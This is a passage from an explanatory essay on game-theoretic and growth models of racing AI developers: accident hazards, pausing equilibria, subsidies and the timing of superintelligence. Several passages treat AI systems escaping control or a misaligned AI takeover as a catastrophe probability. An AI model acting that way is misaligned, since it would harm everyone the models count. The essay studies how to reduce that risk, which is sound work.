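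Gan also varies the number of labs, in two versions of the model. In the main version, the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same as labs are added, so each lab carries a smaller share. As the number of labs rises from two to three to four, research rises from 11% to 50% to 95% of computing power, the most the model allows, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. In the other version, which is closer to the additive assumption as defined here, each lab's frontier carries a fixed hazard. The pressure from the prize contest is greatest with three labs and weakens with more, so each lab may slow down as others join. The total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because the extra frontiers add more risk than the slower pace removes.

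### When developers choose between safety and performance

Trager, Emery-Xu and their co-authors have written several models in which developers trade safety against performance. In the one with Jensen, each developer has a safety score s, the odds that it does not cause a disaster. A score of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance of no disaster. A number θ describes how hard it is to have both safety and performance. When θ is 1, a 1% increase in performance lowers the safety score by about 1%. When θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier, which could happen if customers accept only safe products, as they might with self-driving cars.

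In the base case, where every developer can cause the disaster, two developers that each score 9 have a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of a safe outcome. In the alternate case, where only the winner can cause it, the chance is 90%. Jensen and colleagues do not argue that either case is more realistic. The choice of case matters once the developers differ and a government has to decide which one to help.

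Suppose two developers are alike except that one turns computing power into performance more efficiently, and a government can halve the price of computing power for one of them. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more efficient developer is safer whenever θ is above −1, which covers almost every plausible case. If every developer can cause one, helping the more efficient developer is safer only when θ is high enough. When θ is low, this help widens the gap, and the weaker developer cuts back on safety to keep up. That cutback counts in full when every developer can cause a disaster, because the developers' chances of being safe are multiplied together. When only the winner can, it is weighted by the weaker developer's chance of winning. When θ is very high, giving no subsidy is safer than helping either developer.

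Jensen and colleagues also compare a developer that correctly believes safety is expensive with one that thinks it is cheap and spends too little on it. If only the winner can cause the disaster and the disagreement is large enough, it is always safer to subsidise the developer that thinks safety is expensive. This no longer holds when every developer can cause the disaster.

Suppose the cautious developer has a 95% chance of not causing a disaster, the careless one has a 60% chance, and a subsidy raises the cautious developer's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 78% to 92%. If both can, it is the product of their chances, which stays at 57% because the careless developer is still working. In the full model, the subsidy also changes how much each developer spends on safety, so the product can rise or fall.

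"Caution" can also mean fearing the disaster more. In one example, one developer considers a disaster twice as bad as its rival does. If every developer's safety counts, it is better to subsidise the less worried developer at every value of θ. That developer then has less reason to cut corners, and the more worried one will not sacrifice much safety to catch up. Subsidising the more worried developer pushes its rival to cut corners. When only the winner can cause the disaster, subsidising the less worried developer is better only for moderately high values of θ.

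A funder that wants to help the safest developer therefore needs to know where the danger arises before choosing whom to help. The evidence for these results is limited. Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations exactly, so they chose many settings, calculated the equilibrium at each, and checked that every claim held there. They call the claims robust observations rather than mathematical results. In their model, developers cannot enter or leave the race and each makes its choices only once, so a second developer cannot shorten the period of danger as it does in the two-rate race.

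### Are the accidents independent?

Adding the accident rates assumes that different projects' accidents are independent, as leaks from two separate laboratories are. But a flaw in a training method that every developer uses is closer to the common threshold behind Fudenberg and Koh's frontier hazard.

The risks of different projects can also be partly correlated. Suppose two projects both run to completion, and each has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the combined risk is 36%. Now suppose the projects share a method that has a 50% chance of being harmless, and if it isn't, each project independently has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each project's risk is still 20%, but the combined risk is 32%. If the method would cause a catastrophe in both projects or in neither, the combined risk is 20%.

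The patent race models also assume that each firm progresses independently. In Loury's model the firms' finishing dates are independent, and Reinganum assumes that rivals do not learn each other's research findings. AI developers publish papers, release models and hire one another's staff, so they often advance together. A second developer may therefore do little to shorten the race. The next table gives the risk for two identical developers, each with a progress rate of 4% and an accident rate of 1%.

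| | Second developer halves the length of the race | Second developer does not shorten the race |
|---|---|---|
| Second developer adds its own accident rate | 20% | 33% |
| Second developer adds no danger | 11% | 20% |

One developer working alone also has a risk of 20%. Adding a second developer doesn't change the risk if its progress and accidents are both independent of the first's, or if neither is. It raises the risk if the developers share discoveries but have separate accidents, and lowers it if they make separate discoveries but face a common threshold. A modeller who adds up the accident rates therefore needs to check whether the progress rates add up too.

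### Are small projects dangerous?

Under the additive assumption, every contestant has an accident rate, but the rates need not be equal. A project with weak systems may have a rate close to zero, so adding it barely changes the total risk. Treating a distant laggard as being as dangerous as the leader would exaggerate the risk.

By Gan's numbers, a project's contribution to the risk can shrink quickly when it is behind. Three quarters of a lab's hazard comes in the last three months of the takeoff period, so a lab that follows the same path three months behind the others has built up only a quarter of their hazard when they finish. Suppose two labs finish together, and a third is three months behind and stops when they finish. Gan's figures then imply a 65% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% if all three had finished together and 60% without the third lab. The third lab adds about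 4 percentage points instead of 15.

If the third lab carries on after the race is over, it goes through the most dangerous three months and adds the rest of its hazard. Gan counts each lab's hazard up to that lab's own arrival, so the last lab to arrive adds as much as the first, except that any extra safety research it does in the meantime lowers its hazard.

A developer can also have strong systems and still be behind in the race. It might be nearly as capable as the leader but spend much less on security, or it might run a copy of a leading system that it could not have built itself. Such a developer has little chance of winning, but its accident rate could be as high as the leader's or higher. The additive assumption matters most for developers like this, and less for a small research group with an old model. The danger a trailing developer adds therefore depends mainly on what its systems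 can do and how well it controls them, which its position in the race indicates only roughly.

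## Does the danger come from each project or only from the most advanced one?

When one developer repeats a step that another has already taken, the danger counts twice under additive hazard and once under frontier hazard. The better assumption depends on the kind of accident being considered.

### Separate mistakes and a common threshold

Some accident risks are specific to each project, such as an engineer misconfiguring the network meant to contain a model. A rival that reaches the same capability can make its own mistake, so each project adds to the total risk no matter how many developers reached that capability before it.

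Other accidents would depend on the technology itself. Suppose any system built with current methods escapes its developer's control once its capability reaches some unknown level. If the leader has reached 40 on some capability scale without a disaster, the threshold must be above 40, so a trailing developer that moves from 20 to 30 cannot cross it. This holds even if the trailing developer knows nothing about the leader's work, so the effect is different from learning that the work is safer than people thought.

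Let λ(x) be the chance, per unit of capability, that the threshold lies just beyond x, given that it does not lie below x. If the most advanced developer has reached capability A, the probability that somebody has crossed the threshold is 1 − e^(−Λ), where Λ is the integral of λ(x) from 0 to A. This is the cumulative hazard formula with capability in place of time. The table uses a λ of 1% per unit of capability.

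| Capability reached | Common threshold | Separate mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader 40, no rival | 33% | 33% |
| Leader 40, trailing developer 30 | 33% | 50% |
| Leader 40, rival overtakes and reaches 45 | 36% | 57% |

If the projects share one danger threshold, the rival in the last row adds danger only for the five units beyond the leader, but if each project can make its own mistakes, the rival adds danger for all 45 units.

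A common threshold assumes that a given level of capability is equally dangerous whichever project reaches it. A trailing developer with a different training method or weaker controls might cause a catastrophe at a level that the leader passed safely. The assumption fits better when the projects are more alike. In Gan's model, for example, labs that immediately published all their capability findings would work from one shared frontier with a single hazard.

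### How far the frontier goes

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study how far two firms will develop a technology with this kind of danger. Each firm advances at the same constant speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The disaster ends all profits permanently, but once both firms have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built, with no further risk of disaster.

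Consider a firm whose rival has stopped. If it continues for one more short moment, its future profits rise by some percentage, and it risks losing all of them. It therefore continues as long as

proportional gain in profit per unit of time > λ.

If another month of work raises profits by 5%, the firm continues until the hazard passes 5% a month. The discount rate doesn't affect this decision, because the gain and the loss both apply to the same stream of future profits.

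This rule gives a lower and an upper bound on how far the frontier advances. The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The frontier always reaches at least this point, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never lowers the proportional gain from a firm's own progress. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as it would if its rival had made no progress.

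The ceiling is the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop even if it believed the rival was about to stop too. Before the ceiling, firms with this belief are too optimistic, because each expects to pull ahead of a rival that in fact keeps pace. Past the ceiling, the risk is too great even for a firm that expects to pull ahead.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how far apart the two points can be. Each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology, and a firm that gets ahead takes a larger share. With one set of their values, the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units. A firm that is level with its rival gains 0.8 per unit of time from pulling ahead, so the ceiling is at 3.5. A firm whose rival never started already has most of the market and gains less, so the floor is at 1.9.

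| Where the frontier stops | Technology level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The best common stopping point for the two firms | 1.0 | 22% |
| The floor | 1.9 | 44% |
| The ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

The first row applies if the firms can commit to stopping together. Their shares of the prize then stay equal, so the only gain from further work is growth in the prize itself, 0.3 per unit of time. Even the floor is well beyond this point. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct for these values, both firms stop together at the ceiling.

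Firms never stop at the same time before the ceiling, because either one could gain by continuing alone a little longer. They can stop at different times, and the later one then moves the frontier to some point between the floor and the ceiling.

### Why each firm waits for the other

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh begin their paper with this remark, and their model gives one explanation for his condition.

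When two firms are equally advanced, neither can reduce the danger by stopping alone, because the other keeps advancing the frontier at the same speed. The firm that stops first loses profits to its rival and remains exposed to the same disaster. The danger disappears only when the second firm also stops. Past the ceiling, each firm therefore wants to stop if its rival stops and may want to continue if its rival continues.

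If the firms can see each other, this encourages restraint. When one firm stops at the ceiling, its rival notices. The rival then faces the whole hazard alone, finds further progress no longer worth it, and stops as well. Each firm can work this out in advance, so neither goes past the ceiling.

If the hazard is additive and each firm's work creates half of it, the first firm to stop removes that half, so it has a reason to stop regardless of what its rival does. But the rival then faces a smaller hazard and has less reason to follow. In the example, the hazard at the ceiling would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 when one firm stopped, and the other would continue to a level of about 4.4.

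Fudenberg and Koh themselves suggest that a firm close behind the leader might add almost as much risk as the leader does. In that case, they conjecture, one firm stopping first could embolden the other to race for longer. They have not proved this, but it shows that their ceiling depends partly on frontier hazard.

### Slow news and distrust

Because firms cannot always see at once that a rival has stopped, Fudenberg and Koh assume that they find out after a random delay. During the delay, the profits of the firm that stopped first shrink while its rival continues, and the danger persists. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

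The delay may have to be very long for racing forever to be an equilibrium. In one numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1, all per unit of time. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 units, although disaster strikes after one unit on average. With a delay of 15 units, the news has a one-in-sixteen chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping first can still be worthwhile because racing forever is worth so little. If the technology were less dangerous or the firm more impatient, the news would have to arrive faster for stopping first to be worthwhile.

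When news travels quickly, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second and have a short lead. They may go past the ceiling while each waits for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that, with fast enough news, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. Waiting longer does both firms a lot of harm, and the winner gains only the profit it can earn before its rival finds out.

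Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose that each firm is rational with probability p and otherwise never stops, whatever its rival does. With the same numbers and an average delay of two units, the outcome depends on p:

- If p is below about 9%, no rational firm ever stops, in any equilibrium.
- If p is between 9% and 17%, rational firms may all stop at an agreed moment, but never stopping is also an equilibrium.
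- If p is above 17%, stopping first can be worthwhile even without an agreed moment, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls as trust grows. At a p of 50%, it is at most about 4%.

These percentages are low because racing is very dangerous in the example. They also describe only what rational firms do. If p is 50%, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two firms is the kind that never stops, and under frontier hazard one such firm is enough to cause the disaster.

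A modest improvement in monitoring can make matters worse, even when a larger one would make them better. Suppose p is about 8%. If news about a rival arrives after an average delay of three units, rational firms can still stop together at an agreed moment. If the delay falls to one unit, they no longer can, because each would rather keep going briefly and check that the other has really stopped. If it falls to half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will respond quickly.

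All of this assumes that the danger ends when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh also sketch a case in which the hazard stays at the highest level reached. A firm then stops when its proportional gain falls below λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is the speed at which it is rising, and r is the discount rate. This threshold is lower when the hazard is already high, because the firm has less left to lose. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1, the hazard is rising by 0.05 per unit of time, and the firm's proportional gain is 0.2 per unit of time. The firm stops if the hazard is already 0.1, which puts the threshold at 0.25, but continues if the hazard is 0.4, which puts it at 0.1.

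### A safety threshold that moves

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. There is no danger while the leader is at or below a safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research and advances at a fixed speed g. Above the threshold, the hazard stays the same or rises as the leader moves further from it. If the firms pause above the threshold, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up.

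A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both keep to the safety threshold, it grows at g(α − β). Suppose for now that the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. Starting level with each other and with the threshold, each firm's payoff per unit of its initial profit is

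- 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) if both race forever, and
- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace, which means staying on the threshold.

Pacing is better for both when the danger, λ, is greater than the extra growth from racing, (1 − g)(α − β).

Below this cutoff, tied firms cannot keep pacing in equilibrium. Either firm could race forever and earn at least the racing payoff, whatever its rival did. The racing firm would set the frontier, so the danger would be the same as if both raced, and a slower rival could only increase the racing firm's profits.

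The second cutoff, (1 − g)α, comes from the case where the leader's rival races regardless. If the leader slows down to the threshold, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard λ. The damage from the rival's progress is the same either way, so β does not affect the cutoff. When λ is above this cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival does not.

In general, the hazard changes with distance from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the changing rate does. They look for equilibria in which each firm's choice depends only on the current capabilities and the position of the threshold. The table gives the cutoffs in general and for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

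| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and tied firms cannot pace forever |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing everywhere is not |

A more dangerous technology can therefore be safer in practice. With a constant hazard of 0.4, the firms race and disaster is certain in the long run, but with a hazard of 1.1, firms that start on the threshold can stay there and face no danger. Faster safety progress also helps because it lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.6 moves from the middle row to the bottom row.

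Pacing is a rule for what to do in every situation, but it does not always lead to safety. If the leader is too far above the threshold, it loses too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it races forever.

### The same slowdown with two different endings

In the middle range, a firm cannot get its rival to slow down just by slowing down itself. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate r is 3. The leader is on the safety threshold and its rival is 0.1 units behind. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time.

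Racing immediately is worth 0.3448 to the leader per unit of its initial profit. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and both firms then race, it gets 0.3396. Avoiding danger for a short time doesn't make up for losing its lead, so it prefers to race from the start. If both firms pace after the rival catches up, the leader gets about 0.370, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do at that point.

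Firms that remember the whole history of the race can support pacing by threatening to race. Both keep to the threshold until one leaves it, and then both race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat works exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. They also find that if α is larger than the discount rate plus the hazard, firms can sometimes do even better by taking turns at risky development, so the best course for the two firms is not always the safest.

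The threat depends on noticing a violation. Fudenberg and Koh study a version in which a new system stays hidden inside the firm for a fixed time before deployment. A firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead during this time, and the rival's response comes too late to remove it. Racing is an equilibrium at every lag. Whether pacing can also be one depends on the hazard:

- Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough.
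- Between the cutoffs, if the hazard never reaches the upper one, pacing works only up to a maximum lag.
- At or above the upper cutoff, pacing works at any lag.

The maximum lag is about 0.61 units of time with a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values from the example, but only about 0.09 with a hazard of 0.6. The firms therefore need much faster disclosure when the technology is less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms, such as staff from the evaluation organisation METR, could shorten the lag.

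In this version only deployed systems create danger, so a hidden system cannot cause an accident. Secrecy matters because it increases the gain from cheating. If internal systems were dangerous too, outside evaluators would also have to check whether the hidden work is safe.

### The trailing firm races while the leader waits

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader may pause or slow down, but the trailing firm races at full speed until it catches up. Racing is in the trailing firm's interest, because slowing down would make the leader less willing to wait. If danger comes only from the most advanced project, this is also harmless, because the trailing firm only covers ground that the leader has already covered. A speed limit would then only need to apply to the leader, at least until another firm caught up.

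Under additive hazard, the trailing firm can add substantial risk by racing. Suppose that the leader is six months of full-speed progress above the safety threshold and pauses. The threshold rises at half that speed, so it takes 12 months to reach the leader's level. A rival three months behind races until it matches the leader, then pauses too. Each system above the threshold creates a hazard of 2% a month.

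| What the trailing firm does | Frontier hazard | Additive hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses at once | 21% | 30% |
| Races until it draws level, then pauses | 21% | 38% |

*Probability of catastrophe before safety catches up, in an illustrative example.*

If the trailing firm pauses at once, the threshold rises past it after six months and the firm stops adding to the danger. If it races, it stays above the threshold and adds to the danger for the full 12 months. Under frontier hazard, where only the most advanced project creates danger, the trailing firm's choice makes no difference.

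*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between a leading country and a following one, each with its own frontier and its own hazard. Gan assumes the follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. In this model, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk reduces the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance, because it slows the leader late in the race and lets the follower catch up at a high level of capability. If the hazard came only from the most advanced project, a follower that only caught up would add no risk, and the ceiling could raise the danger only if the follower went on to overtake the leader.

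## Does a longer race mean more danger or less?

Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out time, so if every team worked at half speed, the same team would win with the same safety level. In Tan's game, waiting helps only because the states complete safety research in the meantime. If each month of work carries some risk of an accident, slowing down can make a race more dangerous by adding months.

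### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk by how they depend on time. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from making a transition, however long it takes. Bostrom's example is a minefield, where running across is no safer than walking. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk", as Damon Binder's 2021 post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out. Economists have mostly adopted Ord's term.

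Hurrying reduces state risk by shortening the exposure but does not change step risk. Whether to hurry towards advanced AI therefore depends partly on which risk is larger. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, attributes his dislike of rapid progress in computer hardware to his judgement that the state risks of a world without advanced AI are low compared with the step risk of creating it.

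### Slowing down in the two-rate race

The two-rate race shows how slowing down affects the risk when nobody learns anything during the race. If the contestants together have a progress rate of 10% a month and an accident rate of 2% a month, the probability of catastrophe is 2/(2 + 10), or 16.7%.

| Change | Progress rate | Accident rate | Average length | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
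| None | 10% | 2% | 8.3 months | 16.7% |
| Halve both rates | 5% | 1% | 16.7 months | 16.7% |
| Halve progress only | 5% | 2% | 14.3 months | 28.6% |
| Halve accidents only | 10% | 1% | 9.1 months | 9.1% |

If all the danger is step risk, halving the pace halves both the accident rate and the finishing rate, so the race lasts twice as long and the risk stays at 16.7%. If all the danger is state risk, the accident rate stays the same, and halving the pace raises the risk to 28.6%. A mixture of the two gives a risk in between. If each source accounts for half the accident rate at the original pace, halving the pace lowers the accident rate to 1.5% and raises the risk to 23%.

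As with changes in spending, a slowdown reduces the risk only if it cuts the accident rate by a larger proportion than it cuts progress. It could do so if rushing makes each advance more dangerous, for instance because engineers skip tests. If halving the pace cut the accident rate to a quarter, the risk would fall to 9.1%. Halving the accident rate without slowing down would have the same effect.

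### Why faster growth could be safer

Economists who study long-run growth have made the case for speed on a larger scale. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, argued that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", with technology dangerous enough to destroy it but not yet enough wealth to make people spend heavily on safety. Faster growth would raise the danger at first and improve the chance of long-run survival. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets out the formula behind this:

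hazard = constant × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is consumption, H is the quantity of safety goods, and ε and β say how strongly each affects the danger. With both exponents at 1, doubling consumption doubles the danger unless society doubles its safety goods as well. Richer people gain less from further consumption, so they put more into safety, and the danger rises and then falls. Economists call such a pattern a Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the argument simply: faster growth brings a larger risk each year but fewer years of risk.

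In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that acceleration can also reduce risk for a reason that doesn't depend on wealth. It shortens the time spent at each level of technology. Goff (2025), summarising the paper, notes that acceleration can still increase the danger in the short term. In a 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high.

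In a passage quoted in 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026), they also say of transition risk that running the same dangerous experiments sooner leaves the cumulative risk unchanged. Faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard is convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that doubling the rate more than doubles the danger per year.

For example, suppose that at normal speed the state risks add 0.20 to cumulative hazard and the steps add 0.05. Moving v times as fast reduces the state part to 0.20 / v. The step part stays at 0.05, or grows to 0.05 × v if haste makes each step proportionally more dangerous.

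| Speed | Steps equally dangerous at any speed | Steps more dangerous when rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 36% | 35% |
| Normal | 22% | 22% |
| Double | 14% | 18% |
| Four times | 10% | 22% |

In the left-hand column, going faster is always safer. In the right-hand column, the safest speed is twice the normal one, and going much faster than that is as bad as not speeding up at all. Stopping is never the safest choice while some state risk remains, because exposure to that risk would never end.

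These results apply to an acceleration that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call sector-neutral, which speeds up safety work along with everything else. A race between AI developers instead moves people and computing power towards capability, so the developers may reach each level of capability with less safety work done than at a slower pace. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post, adds that the argument probably fails if the peak in danger is high enough, as it might be with AGI. The post also suggests spending a larger fraction of resources on safety without changing the rate of growth, which would lower the peak rather than get past it faster.

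### What Gan adds to the accident rate

Gan combines state risk, step risk and safety work in one equation for a lab's accident rate:

h = [a(F) + b(F) × v] × e^(−S).

F is the lab's capability, which rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and v is how fast it is rising. a(F) is the state risk of having a system of that capability in use, and b(F) × v is the step risk of training a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both risks. In the baseline, S grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research adds about 1.03 and multiplies the danger at every later capability level by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

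Computing power doubles every six months, but a lab must quadruple its research computing to double its pace of progress. As AI systems improve, they help more with research, making progress up to ten times as fast with the same computing power.

Adding up the accident rate over capability instead of time shows what slowing down does. A lab spends 1/v months on each unit of capability, so

Λ = ∫ [a(F)/v + b(F)] × e^(−S) dF.

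A slower pace increases the state term, doesn't change the step term, and increases S at every level because more months have passed. The larger state term adds danger, and the larger S reduces it.

Half of the full-speed Λ of 1.39 comes from state risk and half from step risk. Suppose all the labs moved at half speed throughout, taking 36 months instead of 18. Without safety learning, the state half would double from 0.69 to 1.39 and the step half would stay at 0.69, so the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 87.5%. With Gan's rate of learning, the probability would fall to about 43%. (The 87.5% and 43% figures come from applying Gan's equations and are not results in the paper.) Gan likewise concludes that without safety learning, every extra month adds danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

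For delay to help, safety knowledge must also grow with time. If it came only from working with each new generation of systems, S would be the same at a given capability however long the labs took to get there, and delay would only add exposure. Gan assumes that a month of safety research yields as much at the beginning of the takeoff as at the end. Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume that the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed whatever the firms do.

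### Who would accept another month?

Gan defines the "value of a month", or V, as the net cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. At the racing pace, arriving a month later with more safety knowledge removes about 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard, but the longer exposure adds back about 2.6, so V is a little over 8 points. V shrinks as the labs slow down, because there is less hazard left to remove.

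The racing hurdle of 8.3% follows from what a lab gains by arriving a month earlier. With three labs, the gain has two parts:

- Profits come a month sooner, which is worth 0.25% at Gan's discount rate.
- A month's head start raises the lab's chance of winning the main prize by about 1.7 percentage points from one third. The prize is worth three times what each lab keeps if it loses, so this raises the lab's expected payoff by 2.5%.

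Against this total of 2.75%, the lab sets only the danger from its own work, which is a third of the industry's. It goes on speeding up until V/3 is 2.75%, or V is about 8.3%. For N labs the rule is

V = N × r + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan's values are 0.25%, 0.075 and one half. The extra r's beyond the first are the hazard externality.

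If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains a head start and the labs together bear all the danger they count, so the hurdle is just r.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

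The first year of delay reduces the hazard most, removing about 0.75 of cumulative hazard, or 0.06 a month, while the next 39 months remove an average of 0.015 a month. The labs can finish with only 0.06% of their computing power going to research because their total computing power keeps growing, reaching nearly 3,000 times its original size after 69 months. For the same reason, a modest cut in research causes little delay. Halving research from 50% to 25% of computing power delays arrival only from 18 months to about 22.

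The rule has to cover every lab. By Gan's numbers, a lab that slows down alone achieves much less, but labs would choose the common pace without a rule if they published every capability finding immediately.

Competition also weakens the other remedy in the two-rate race, which was to halve the accident rate and keep the same pace. If safety research were 25% more productive, the risk at the original pace would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would find speed less dangerous and raise the share of their computing power used for capability research to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

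### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from a forecasting group. Its example has three frontier companies and a takeoff that would last 1.5 years at full speed with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Limits on each company's assessed risk might cut that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The AI Futures Project offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

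Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would result in a 40% risk, and chooses the rate of safety learning to match. The pause reduces the later cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49 and adds 0.02 while it lasts, for a total of 0.51, which corresponds to the 40% risk. The model is therefore not evidence that delay makes AI safer, because Gan built that in. If delay does help, the model can show how far competing labs would depart from the pace they would choose together, and roughly how much worse the outcome would be.

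If delay brought less benefit, with safety research yielding only three quarters as much, racing labs would put 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows, and the risk would reach 89%. A shorter takeoff weakens the case for slowing down. With the same 75% packed into nine months, each month of exposure is so dangerous that a month at the 50% research share is worth roughly half its baseline value.

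Gan also runs the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the figure Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. A 12-month pause then cuts the risk to 10%, and the common rule cuts it to 3.8%. The value of a month at the racing pace is 1.7% instead of 8.3%. Racing labs still go much faster than they would together, but the gap is 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the model can no longer reproduce labs that race at 50%, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push them past that share. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

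### When to pause

Gan's equations also give a rule for the timing of a pause. Let R be the cumulative hazard still to come and a the state risk per month at the moment the labs stop. A pause of L months adds a × (1 − e^(−0.086L))/0.086 of exposure and removes R × (1 − e^(−0.086L)) of later danger. The factor in brackets is the same in both, so a pause of any length helps if

0.086 × R > a,

and does harm otherwise. At the start, the left side is about 12% a month and the right side 0.24%. By month 15, halfway up the capability scale, the figures are 9% and 5.3%. By month 17 they are 5.7% and 18%.

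| When the labs pause for 12 months | With safety learning | Without safety learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | 75% |
| At the start | 40% | 76% |
| Month 15 | 67% | 87% |
| Month 17 | 90% | 97% |

*Probability of catastrophe, calculated from Gan's equations with computing power frozen during the pause.*

In this calculation an early pause is by far the best, because knowledge gained early protects every later stage and an early system is not very dangerous to have around. The AI Futures Project instead wants most of the extra time late in the takeoff, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research, whereas the labs in Gan's model learn at a constant rate.

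The calculation also assumes that the labs keep using their strongest systems while they pause. This makes month 17 look so bad because Gan attributes half of the total danger to state risk, and most of it falls in a few weeks. If the labs locked those systems away and the state risk disappeared, a 12-month pause at month 17 would lower the risk to about 62%. A late pause therefore works only if the labs stop using their newest systems as well as stop building better ones.

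### The case against waiting

Bostrom (2026) makes the most developed recent argument for hurrying in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares creating superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-aligned superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if mortality stayed at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching immediately has a probability q of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − q) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any q below 97%.

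That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom next asks how long to wait if the risk falls in the meantime. Let m_0 be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, let m_1 be the rate after a success, 1/1,400 or 0.07%, and let d be the yearly rate at which waiting reduces the risk. One more year costs lives at the rate m_0 and gains safety at the rate d. The two balance, and the best moment to launch arrives, when the risk has fallen to

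q = (m_0 − m_1) / (m_0 + d).

| Fall in risk per year of waiting | Launch once the risk is | Wait if the risk starts at 75% | Wait if it starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% or lower | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 13 years | 3 years |
| 64%, as in Gan's model | 2.3% | 3.4 years | 2.3 years |

*Calculated from Bostrom's formula.*

So waiting for years is optimal even under this formula if the risk is high and waiting reduces it. At Gan's rate of learning, the optimal delay is longer than the racing labs would accept. Bostrom advises moving quickly until AGI is possible and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before deploying it, since he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent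 in present circumstances.

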